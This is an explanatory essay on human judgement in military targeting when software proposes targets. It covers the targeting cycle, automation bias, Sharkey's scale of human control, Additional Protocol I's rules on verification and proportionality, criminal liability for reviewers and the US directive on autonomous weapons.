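# Human judgement in choosing military targets: selecting a target versus approving one that software proposes

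## Selecting a target and approving a proposed one

Military targeting means deciding what an armed force will attack, and with what. For most of its history, people did all of this work, from finding a possible target and arguing that it was worth attacking to asking a commander to agree. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems, which are software that gives people information or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Some of these systems propose targets, and a person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects each one. Lawyers, soldiers and researchers disagree about whether that still counts as human judgement, and much of the disagreement is about the difference between target selection and target approval. Target selection means deciding that a force will attack a particular person, object or group. Target approval means accepting or rejecting a target that someone or something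 else has proposed.

Militaries want the software in large part because it can propose many targets quickly. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study by the London defence institute RUSI. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty people working eight-hour shifts.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst following lorries from an enemy ammunition depot notices that some of them stop at night at a building on the edge of a town. She asks for more imagery, learns that a bakery occupies the front rooms, works out when its staff are in, and considers whether the lorries might be delivering flour. She concludes that the back of the building is an ammunition store, writes up the case and nominates the building as a target.

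Now suppose that a program finds the building instead. It combines vehicle tracks, intercepted calls and drone footage, compares the result with earlier targets and gives the building a high score. A reviewer sees the coordinates, the label "ammunition store" and a few images, and accepts or rejects the target. The analyst and the reviewer may both be right about the building, but the reviewer has done much less of the work.

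### The targeting cycle

Most armed forces organise that work as a cycle. The US version, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), involves many people in "selecting and prioritizing targets". The commander first sets objectives and criteria. In target development, analysts then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and assess how much each part matters and how easily an attack could disable it. When a particular building looks promising, an analyst nominates it for development and opens an electronic folder. Analysts add information to the folder until the building meets the standard for a candidate target.

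Vetting comes next, and it is optional. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to look again at targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may also have a civilian use, such as the bakery. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest ones. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

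The second kind of nomination comes only at this stage. A part of the force, usually called a component, puts the finished target forward for attack in a given period. Staff merge these nominations into a draft list in order of priority, match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the list, rejects it or approves it with changes. After orders go out, the forces carrying out the attack confirm the target's identity and check that it still matters.

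Several people in this process share in selecting the bakery, and at least one of them has reasoned from the raw evidence to the conclusion that the building is a military target. Everyone later in the chain can rely on that reasoning or dispute it.

Militaries can now use software at most of these steps. According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is more aspiration than fact, and current and near-future uses start at target development. Programs reportedly identify people as possible targets because data on their habits resemble data on earlier suspects, and then rank the results. During execution, software can track a target's location, and afterwards it can help assess the damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Artificial intelligence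 in military decision making* (2024) adds choosing weapons and estimating civilian harm to the tasks that such software can support.

In *Beyond Targeting*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more guarded about using software to choose weapons. They judge that it can gather information on weapons and aircraft but is unlikely to match them to targets reliably. They see more value in using it to keep target lists consistent. Staffs have built recent lists in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies end up with different information. If new information puts a building on the no-strike list but someone works from yesterday's copy, the building could be struck and people killed. A single shared database would help prevent this. The same tools can generate slides for the briefing at which a commander decides whether to approve a target,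 so software can also play a part in approval.

How much this distinction matters depends partly on the stage of the targeting cycle. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends the Israeli army's practice by arguing that its systems work only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that corroboration and review by legal advisers come later. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, in effect reply that identification, selection and nomination are core targeting functions, and that software which performs them can exclude people from legally significant decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because software used only at an early stage can still produce the list of candidate targets. Later reviewers will catch a bakery wrongly proposed as a target only if they go back to the evidence.

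The time available also varies. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. US regional commands keep databases and folders on these targets, sometimes from before any fighting starts. An air campaign then handles hundreds of them in each planning cycle, which CSET says takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of execution. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during an operation, or known ones that nobody had scheduled, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in both but accept that there may be less information on file about a target that appears at short notice.

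A software proposal therefore carries different weight in each setting. Several analysts may have reviewed a planned target before a program ranks it, though its file may also be out of date. If a program flagged a building only that morning, the file may consist mostly of the proposal and one reviewer's look at it.

### What the reviewer starts with

The reviewer starts with the building, which the analyst reached only by working from the lorries. Other people have already determined which places can become candidates by choosing the program's data and the score a place needs to join the list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, is more optimistic about the same change, in which people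 move from assembling the picture to interpreting it while software influences what they see and notice.

The analyst and the reviewer also see different evidence. The analyst knows about the flour because she looked for an innocent explanation. The reviewer's screen may show only the items that raised the score, and a program with no data on bakeries can't display anything about them. The reviewer can reject a bad proposal, but the queue leaves out any target the program didn't propose, such as the real ammunition store two streets away or another target that would serve the same purpose with fewer civilians nearby.

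An analyst selecting targets has to show why a building is one, and if the analyst does nothing, the building stays off every list. When software proposes the building, it is already labelled as a target and stays in the queue until a reviewer decides. Formally the default may be the same, since no attack follows without approval, but in practice a reviewer who wants to reject the building has to find a reason why it is not a target.

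Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give several reasons to expect that reviewers will seldom make the effort to look for grounds to reject a proposed target. The proposals are already in front of them, while grounds for rejection take work to find. Anchoring also keeps later judgements closer to a first suggestion than they would otherwise be. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software is held personally responsible, while one who accepts a bad proposal can blame the software. Most of these reasons apply general psychology to targeting, so they support an expectation about reviewers but don't show how often reviewers defer to the software.

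*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes target nomination from other military software by the kind of work people hand over. Software that translates intercepted calls takes over analytical labour, while software that nominates targets lets people offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets".

Armies don't have to use software that way. Pfaff imagines an operations centre where a model flags an oddly dispersed group of armoured vehicles. The flag starts an inquiry, which the soldiers conduct themselves. They form their own hypotheses (perhaps the vehicles are a feint, or cover for something more valuable) and adjust the model to search for signs of either.

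### Commanders have always approved other people's targets

An obvious objection is that commanders were approving targets proposed by others long before targeting software existed. A US commander's staff find the targets, argue for them and rank them, and the commander approves the list, rejects it or approves it with changes. The pressure to accept a list also predates the software. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, which gives them a reason to leave the list alone. If approval were incompatible with judgement, those commanders would not have been exercising judgement either.

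The commander could rely on the staff's reasoning. Under the US procedure, the people who plan the attack receive the target together with the nominating staff's argument linking it to the effect the commander wants. The commander can call in the analyst and ask about the flour. The analyst can say how sure she is and what would change her mind. She also answers for her part in the decision, whereas Blanchard and Bruun note that legal responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

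A person may have much less to question when software proposes the target. According to Pfaff, many current systems produce plausible recommendations without giving users access to the reasoning behind them. Pfaff also says that a person can check whether a program has correctly labelled an object as a tank by looking at the image, but may have nothing to check a prediction of an enemy's intentions against. In the case of the bakery, a person can look at the image to confirm that it shows a building with lorries outside, but the claim that the building is an ammunition store may depend on inferences that no photograph can settle.

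An analyst who misreads flour deliveries makes one mistake, or a few, but a program that misreads them can repeat the mistake for every bakery in the city before anyone notices the pattern. Human staffs also defer to rank, grow attached to their theories and lose track of spreadsheets, while a well-designed program could record exactly which data led to each proposal. The advantage of a human proposer is therefore that someone has examined the case and can defend it, rather than accuracy as such. If that staff member has only accepted a machine's proposal, the commander who signs the list is approving that acceptance, and may not know that the staff member didn't select the target.

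### Automation bias

The usual name for this danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of searching and judging for oneself. Amoroso and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a person keeps deferring to the machine despite warning signs or contrary information that the person could have retrieved. Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias, since the machine may well be right more often than its user.

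Relying too much on the software produces two kinds of error. The first is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the program labels a bakery an ammunition store, and the reviewer takes the lorries outside as confirmation. The second is missing something because the program did not flag it. The screen shows no civilians, so the reviewer assumes there are none, but the program had no data for the hours when the bakers arrive.

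Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, traces both errors to fast, automatic thinking, which accepts suggestions readily and builds a coherent story from whatever evidence is present. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone sees the wolf that is hunting his goats. A reviewer with time might look for the wolf, but stress or a deadline makes that less likely. Laboratory studies of people who supervise machines have found the first error in particular, including with a simulated missile-control interface.

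### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, turned this research into a scale of human control over attacks. Sharkey's chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) covers the subject at greater length.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
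| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey uses "selects" for what the program does at level 3, although there it only proposes, since nothing happens until a person agrees.

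The analyst's bakery case is closest to level 1. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, has another version of the scale, which describes that level as a person who "engages with and selects a target". Level 1 is still a demanding standard. Sharkey wants whoever launches the attack to have full awareness of the target area at that moment and a way to call the attack off, and a commander with a three-day-old folder may have neither.

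The reviewer's bakery belongs at level 3 if proposals arrive one at a time for a yes or no. If the reviewer picks from a list, the procedure moves up to level 2, though Sharkey warns that a ranked list encourages people to take the top entry. The difference between these levels is small, and it can depend on the reviewer's workload rather than on how the screen presents the proposals. A reviewer with forty proposals and time to examine five is choosing from a list, while one who must get through all forty by evening is approving them.

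Sharkey's flat rejection of level 3 is harder to defend than the order of the scale. If "staff" replaced "program" in the table, level 3 would describe how commanders have long worked. The objection must therefore rest on something particular to machine proposals, such as the missing reasoning or the pace, and an army could in principle improve both. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed a more flexible approach, using a slightly modified version of the scale, in which the required level depends on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks.

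### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Level 5 describes an autonomous weapon system: a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system stops short of that. It can propose the bakery, but a person has to act on the proposal. (US policy also recognises a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.)

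Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by the kind of decision people make. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes a general decision, for instance that it may attack a certain type of target within a certain area, and the weapon selects the particular targets during the attack. The user of a decision-support system decides on the particular target. So if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, and the safeguards are mostly limits on where, for how long and against what it may operate. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone has to accept it before an attack follows, so safety depends on whether users can and do challenge the output.

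Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that decision-support software that mass-produces targets could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons do. Wood and colleagues add that autonomous weapons may be less likely than such software to let people offload decisions, and that the problems with the more limited weapons largely concern whether they work reliably. Someone who has accepted the fortieth proposal of the day may feel that the machine made the decision, whereas a person who launches an anti-radar missile knows that they chose to use it.

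The hardware also does not always determine whether a system supports an operator's decision or acts autonomously. In the manual mode of the US Patriot air-defence system, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target alone. Operators' habits can have a similar effect without a change of mode. Blanchard and Bruun warn that operators who passively approve whatever a decision-support system recommends are using it as a de facto autonomous weapon.

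## What the law of armed conflict asks of the person who approves an attack

The law of armed conflict has no rule about who or what may propose a target. Its main rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and apply to the people who plan or decide on an attack. Whether a reviewer who accepts a proposed target has complied with these rules depends on what the reviewer and earlier staff did to check the proposal. Lawyers disagree about how much of that checking software may do.

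### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may not aim at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ammunition store behind the bakery meets both conditions, but it stops being a military objective once the enemy has emptied it for good. The Protocol defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

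Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Article 57 turns these rules into precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off plans for a disproportionate attack. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must select the one that endangers civilians least. "Select" here means only choosing among objectives that the attacker already knows to be military. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time can't compare the danger to civilians across objectives, so someone else has to make that comparison.

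Even after approval, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a law professor at Exeter, traces a separate duty on those who launch an attack to the drafters' worry that earlier observations might be partly wrong or out of date. If a reviewer accepts the bakery as a target at nine and a drone shows a queue for bread at noon, the earlier approval doesn't settle whether the attack may go ahead.

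At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now read "plan or decide" more widely. Under the British military manual, responsibility falls on anyone with any discretion in how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. On that reading, a reviewer who is free to refuse a target shares the duty with the commander who signs the list.

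### Treaty and custom

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

Those six states still have to follow customary law, meaning rules that states observe because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists target verification as one of these rules. Wolf thinks the customary duty probably also covers wars against armed groups (*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, *Israel Law Review*, 2025). Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that attacking a civilian for taking part in hostilities requires "information which has been most thoroughly verified". The Pentagon's law-of-war manual lists feasible precautions,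 and the first is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information.

Customary law therefore supplies the main rules for some of the states most involved in this debate. It also governs the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Because the parties have no agreed treaty text, they have more room to argue about details, such as how much doubt should stop an attack.

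### How much checking is enough

An early ICRC draft would have required attackers to *ensure* that they had identified a target as military. Britain objected that nobody could meet such an absolute duty, and Belgium said the obligation should concern the means attackers use, since they cannot guarantee the result. The negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible". States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to troops who would have to go and look at the target, and other demands on the drones that could observe it.

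Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and so obligatory, when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians has no exception for military disadvantage. Suppose a change to the software would halve the share of its proposals that are not lawful targets. In every 200 proposals, the change would remove 20 false ones if that share started at 20%, but only one if it started at 1%. An army might have to accept a month's delay for the first improvement but not for the second.

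Sari divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective;
- confirming that what the force is about to hit is what it checked.

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for another building. The planners failed at the last task, so a correct legal assessment of the intended building did not protect the people in the embassy.

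The duty to verify applies to the particular building or person, so it isn't enough that ammunition stores in general are lawful targets. At the trial of the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, his defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence to support that claim and found none. Likewise, under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not complete verification, and the attacker must keep reassessing the target until the attack.

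Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as "a house or other dwelling". A queue of proposals reverses this default, because it presents each person or object to the reviewer as a proposed target.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Sari collects several answers:

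| Source | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even "slight doubt" requires more information |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC's version as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari prefers no fixed threshold and would let the required certainty vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

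Courts and expert manuals judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander could have believed in the same circumstances. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. A reviewer is therefore judged on the care taken before the attack, whether or not the target later proves to have been military. That care includes gathering information, so a reviewer can't use a thin file as an excuse if more information was easy to get.

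### Why it might not matter who proposes the target

Sari defends a version of the view that the law regulates how good the precautions are, not who or what carries them out. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on attacks, but it does not bar them from using instruments or reserve the four tasks for humans. Sari cites William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, who calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a human or something else performs the precautions. Sari also cites the Geneva lawyer Marco Sassòli, who holds that the rules address humans, but that those humans may set the terms of an attack in advance and be absent when it happens, provided that the machine has the information it needs.

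The presumption of civilian status doesn't change Sari's view, because a program that holds back whenever its confidence falls below a set level does what the presumption requires. Whether that level is high enough is a question about how good the system is.

Sari writes mainly about autonomous weapons, where nobody approves the individual target. If the argument works there, it should work more easily for decision-support software, which leaves the decision to a person. The defence of Israeli practice in *JUSTICE*, which relies on later review by legal advisers, has a similar structure. Other writers dispute the premise that machines are unfit for the task. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critiques based on machines' lack of human qualities, including the claim that such weapons could never comply with the law because they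 lack human understanding. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) contends that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the rule of distinction does not impose.

Sari still accepts that people must take part if they can verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Under this view, an army can leave people out only if the machine can verify targets to the required level of certainty and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian cost. The army therefore has to know how well its software performs. It can't establish this just by saying that a person approved every target or that the software is usually right.

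### Reasoning that only people may do

The ICRC takes the opposite view. In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes at length, it accepts that machines may do technical work but insists that decisions about lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes". For instance, whether a person is a civilian can depend on context and values that a general target profile can't capture.

Several lawyers find support for this in the wording or purpose of the rules. Damian Copeland points to terms such as "recognise" and "doubt", which seem to presuppose a human mind. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that attackers have a duty to exercise discretion, which an automated system lacks. Sadjad Soltanzadeh goes further, arguing as a matter of logic that if respecting a norm is a person's own obligation, that person cannot hand it over to a machine, however capable the machine is.

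Sari's main objection is that a person launching an autonomous weapon cannot verify the particular target, because the weapon has not yet selected it. If only humans may do the legal part of verification, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari infers from this that the ban on delegation must be abandoned.

That objection is much weaker against decision-support software, because the proposal a reviewer receives identifies a particular house at particular coordinates, and a person can consider its legal status before anyone attacks. Someone who holds that people must do the legal reasoning therefore doesn't have to call the software unlawful, and need only ask whether a person actually did that reasoning.

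Dorsey and Bo raise that question about the systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza. They reject the assumption that such software merely helps people decide and so needs little legal scrutiny. They argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight, and they connect these problems to the duty to take precautions.

It is hard to say whose reasoning counts. In an ordinary headquarters, analysts, lawyers and pilots share the work of verification, and it would be odd to demand more of a reviewer than of any of them. This view can reasonably require only that someone in the chain has worked out from evidence why the house is a military objective.

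### Approval by someone who can check

Under a third view, software may do much of the work, but approval is meaningful only if the reviewer can check the proposal for errors.

Much of the reasoning for it comes from Wolf, whose argument is broader. In verification, a reviewer's job is to find and reject false proposals. The share of false proposals that reviewers reject is their catch rate, which Wolf calls the detection rate. Reviewers can find errors in two ways.

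One option is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and asks whether it seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole calculation in the time a military operation allows, and concedes that the test may amount to gut feeling. How well it works would probably depend on the time available, the reviewers' training and working hours, and how understandable the software is.

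A reviewer can also check evidence that the software did not use. If a program flagged the bakery from vehicle tracks and phone calls, the reviewer could have someone watch for crates going in at night. This extra check takes time, and reviewers will sometimes reject real targets because of it.

*Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, gives a reason to insist on such a check: using software to speed up parts of the targeting cycle risks encouraging people to rely too much on unverified output.

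But Wolf also shows why it isn't enough to judge the reviewer. The army can reduce errors before the review by choosing better data, raising the score a target needs or not using the software for a particular job. Even a skilled reviewer may not make up for a bad program, and a tired one may do little harm if the earlier process was well tested. Wolf argues that the duty extends to every stage at which someone could feasibly reduce the risk of attacking civilians.

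Article 57 does not specify who may perform the tasks, which seems to support Sari on that narrow question. For most buildings proposed as targets, though, doing "everything feasible" still means having a reviewer who can check them. Buildings stay where they are, people can often find out more about them with modest effort, and a mistake may kill a family. The three views differ most clearly when a human check would take too long, as with a missile battery defending a ship. In that case Sari would allow a sufficiently reliable machine to do the verification, while the ICRC would still want people to have made the legal assessment beforehand.

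### A flagged house, a score and one image

Suppose a reviewer receives a proposed target, a house labelled "weapons store", with a score of 87 out of 100 and one overhead image. The image shows a two-storey building with a van outside.

The reviewer first needs to know why the house is supposed to be a target. Weapons inside could make it a military objective. If the label had been "residence of a fighter", the target would be the man, and the reviewer would have to check that he is a fighter and that he is the person now in the house. Wolf separates these steps because software may use different data for each and make different errors. If each step were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, both would be right only 81% of the time.

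The reviewer then checks when the program last received data about the house, and whether several sources pointed to it or one phone number appeared in several databases. Danish doctrine calls for more than one type of information, preferably from independent sources. The image may add nothing if the program used it to calculate the score, and even a recent one can't show what is inside the house. But the reviewer can compare the roof and the street with the coordinates to make sure that this is the house the file describes.

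The score is harder to interpret. Wolf explains that such programs often rely on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany the legally relevant fact. In a war between regular armies, a uniform is a good proxy because it shows that someone belongs to the armed forces, which makes them a lawful target. Fighters who hide among civilians wear no uniform, so a program may combine many weak signs. In one of Wolf's invented examples, someone who shows all ten of a program's signs has a 90 per cent chance of being a target. With nine, the chance might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which sign is missing.

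A score of 87 might mean that the house matches 87 per cent of a pattern, or that it ranks above 87 per cent of the other houses. It is a probability only if someone has compared earlier scores with what was found in the buildings, and only for places similar to those checked.

Even a program that does very well in tests can produce mostly false proposals if real targets are rare. In a town of 10,000 houses where 100 hold weapons, a program might flag 90 of those 100, along with 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 houses. Reviewers would then receive 288 proposals, of which only 90, or 31 per cent, would be real weapons stores, and that falls short of even Norway's standard of "more likely than not".

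The army could raise the score that a house needs before it joins the queue. Wolf gives another invented case in which a person who fully matches the pattern has a 99 per cent probability of being a target, but half of the real targets don't fully match. Requiring a full match would spare more civilians but miss that half. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to balance these two kinds of error, usually long before the reviewer starts work, and this is also a decision about precautions.

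The score can count as part of verification. It is useful evidence about reliability if the army has tested the program in similar conditions and the reviewer knows what share of proposals with this score were false. It still doesn't show that the weapons remain in the house or that the coordinates are right. An untested score adds very little, and accepting the house as a target because the score is high means using the proposal to confirm itself.

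With only these three items, the reviewer should reject the house as a target or send it back with questions. The Protocol's presumption applies, and another day of watching would probably be feasible unless someone had reason to think the weapons were about to move. If the proposal concerned a launcher preparing to fire rockets at a town, the reviewer might lawfully act on less evidence, because waiting would endanger people in the town and the image could show the launcher itself.

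### Weighing civilian harm

If another day of watching confirms that the weapons are in the house, the reviewer or the commander then has to decide whether the civilian harm that an attack would probably cause is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" advantage of destroying them. This decision about proportionality calls for a different kind of judgement from verification, which establishes the facts about the house.

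Software may help with the factual parts of that question, such as how many people sleep in the house, how far the blast would reach and perhaps whether a smaller bomb would do. But there is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Suppose six people live upstairs. If the ground floor holds a few old rifles, most people would call six deaths excessive. If it holds rockets that the enemy will fire at a crowded town tomorrow, a reasonable commander might decide otherwise, even with the same estimate of civilian deaths. The score of 87 measures neither the expected civilian deaths nor the military advantage of the attack.

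Some lawyers think programmers could build in cautious limits on civilian harm. Sari, who would let machines do much of the verification, reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality involves. Sari adds that nobody can weigh the harm until they know the particular target and its surroundings. Reviewers of software proposals know the target, so they or the commander can weigh the harm. An army could also program its software to drop any proposal with civilians nearby. That would lose many targets, and it would avoid many of these judgements but not all, because it is hard to find an attack that endangers no civilian property.

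*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the ICRC's journal, warns that relying too much on computer models could displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Casualty limits might have this effect. Some forces require a more senior officer to approve an attack if expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. That number determines only who must review the attack. A reviewer who accepts a strike on a house because the screen shows "expected deaths: 3, within limit" has not considered whether three deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage expected from that strike.

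### When a wrong approval is a crime

A reviewer who checks too little may put the state in breach of Article 57 without committing a crime, because prosecutors must also prove the reviewer's state of mind to get a conviction.

Article 85 of the Protocol makes it a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack, if this causes death or serious injury, or to wilfully launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilfully" to include recklessness, where a person sees the risk and accepts it, but not negligence. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a defendant must at least have been aware that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events. For disproportionate attacks, its statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

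A reviewer who honestly believes that the house is a weapons store is therefore unlikely to be guilty of a war crime, even if they were careless in forming that belief. A reviewer who sees children's beds through the window, knows that there are no weapons and accepts the proposal anyway may well be guilty of one.

The hard case is a reviewer who knows that about seven in ten proposals are false and accepts all of them without checking. This reviewer can be practically certain that some of the attacks will hit ordinary homes, but not that any particular attack will. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict. Under the stricter test of intent and knowledge, the defence would argue that the reviewer hoped each house was a real target. No international court appears to have tried such a case.

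A reviewer's liability may also depend on whether the reviewer "directs" the attack. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the International Criminal Court defined this as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Claiming that the software did the selecting seems a weak defence where no attack can go ahead without the reviewer's agreement, because that agreement turns a suggestion into an intended target. If a commander takes the final decision, the reviewer might instead be liable for knowingly assisting.

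Under Article 86, a superior can also face criminal or disciplinary penalties if they knew that a subordinate was breaching the rules, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take the feasible steps to stop it. An audit showing that reviewers accept every proposed target within seconds might be such information. Criminal charges may still fail if the reviewers were merely careless, in which case military discipline and the responsibility of the state remain.

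### Whether armies must review the software first

Article 36 requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. It is unclear whether this covers software that only recommends targets.

Such a program is probably not a weapon. Sari finds that military manuals from many countries define weapons by their capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Sari excludes decision-support systems because they have no physical effect of their own. Australia's definition includes intangible devices, but only those meant to cause injury or damage. The term weapon *system* is broader and includes the sensors and control computers that a weapon needs to work. Targeting software inside a missile would be part of a weapon system, but a program that ranks houses for analysts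 in an office probably would not. Sari notes that Mustafa Can Sati disagrees with this distinction in a recent doctoral thesis.

Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare, however. Wolf calls the use of such software to classify people or objects a method of warfare, and warns that it may amount to an indiscriminate attack if an extremely high share of the proposals are false and reviewers don't correct them. If classification is a method, a state party to the Protocol should have to review it before use. This seems the better reading, since a ranking program can change whom an army attacks more than a new type of bomb would. It is disputed whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the treaty, though the US Army has its own regulation on legal reviews of weapons.

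Article 57 may lead to a similar result. Wolf's first precaution is to find out how often the software's proposals are false, which nobody can do properly during an attack. The number of false proposals that get approved also depends on the reviewers. If 20 of every 100 proposals are false, 2 remain when reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, and 18 remain when they catch 10 per cent. A legal review that tested only the program would give the same result in both cases.

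## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but since 2012 it has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, on how much of an attack a weapon may carry out without a person. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It binds only the Department of Defense, which can change it or waive parts of it because it is policy rather than law.

The directive's central rule, which is in both versions, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines an appropriate level, but both define target selection and categorize a weapon by whether a person or the weapon itself selects targets.

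### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives these definitions:

- an autonomous weapon system can, after activation, both select targets and engage them with no further action by an operator;
- a semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected;
- an operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system";
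- target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

To engage a target means to attack it. A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who sends missiles against that formation has selected its tanks without choosing each one. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific target group.

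The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't have to guide it all the way. Some "fire and forget" missiles find their target only after launch, but they still count as semi-autonomous if the operator follows procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the selected target. If a fishing boat has drifted to where the selected warship was, the missile may hit the boat. That would be an unintended engagement, but the missile would still be semi-autonomous.

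The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a force is to engage a target, which is close to the ordinary idea of deciding to attack. The 2023 version replaced "determination" with "identification", which software can do. If a program labels a bakery an ammunition store and proposes attacking it, the new wording could mean that the program has selected the bakery and that the person who accepts the proposal is doing something other than selecting.

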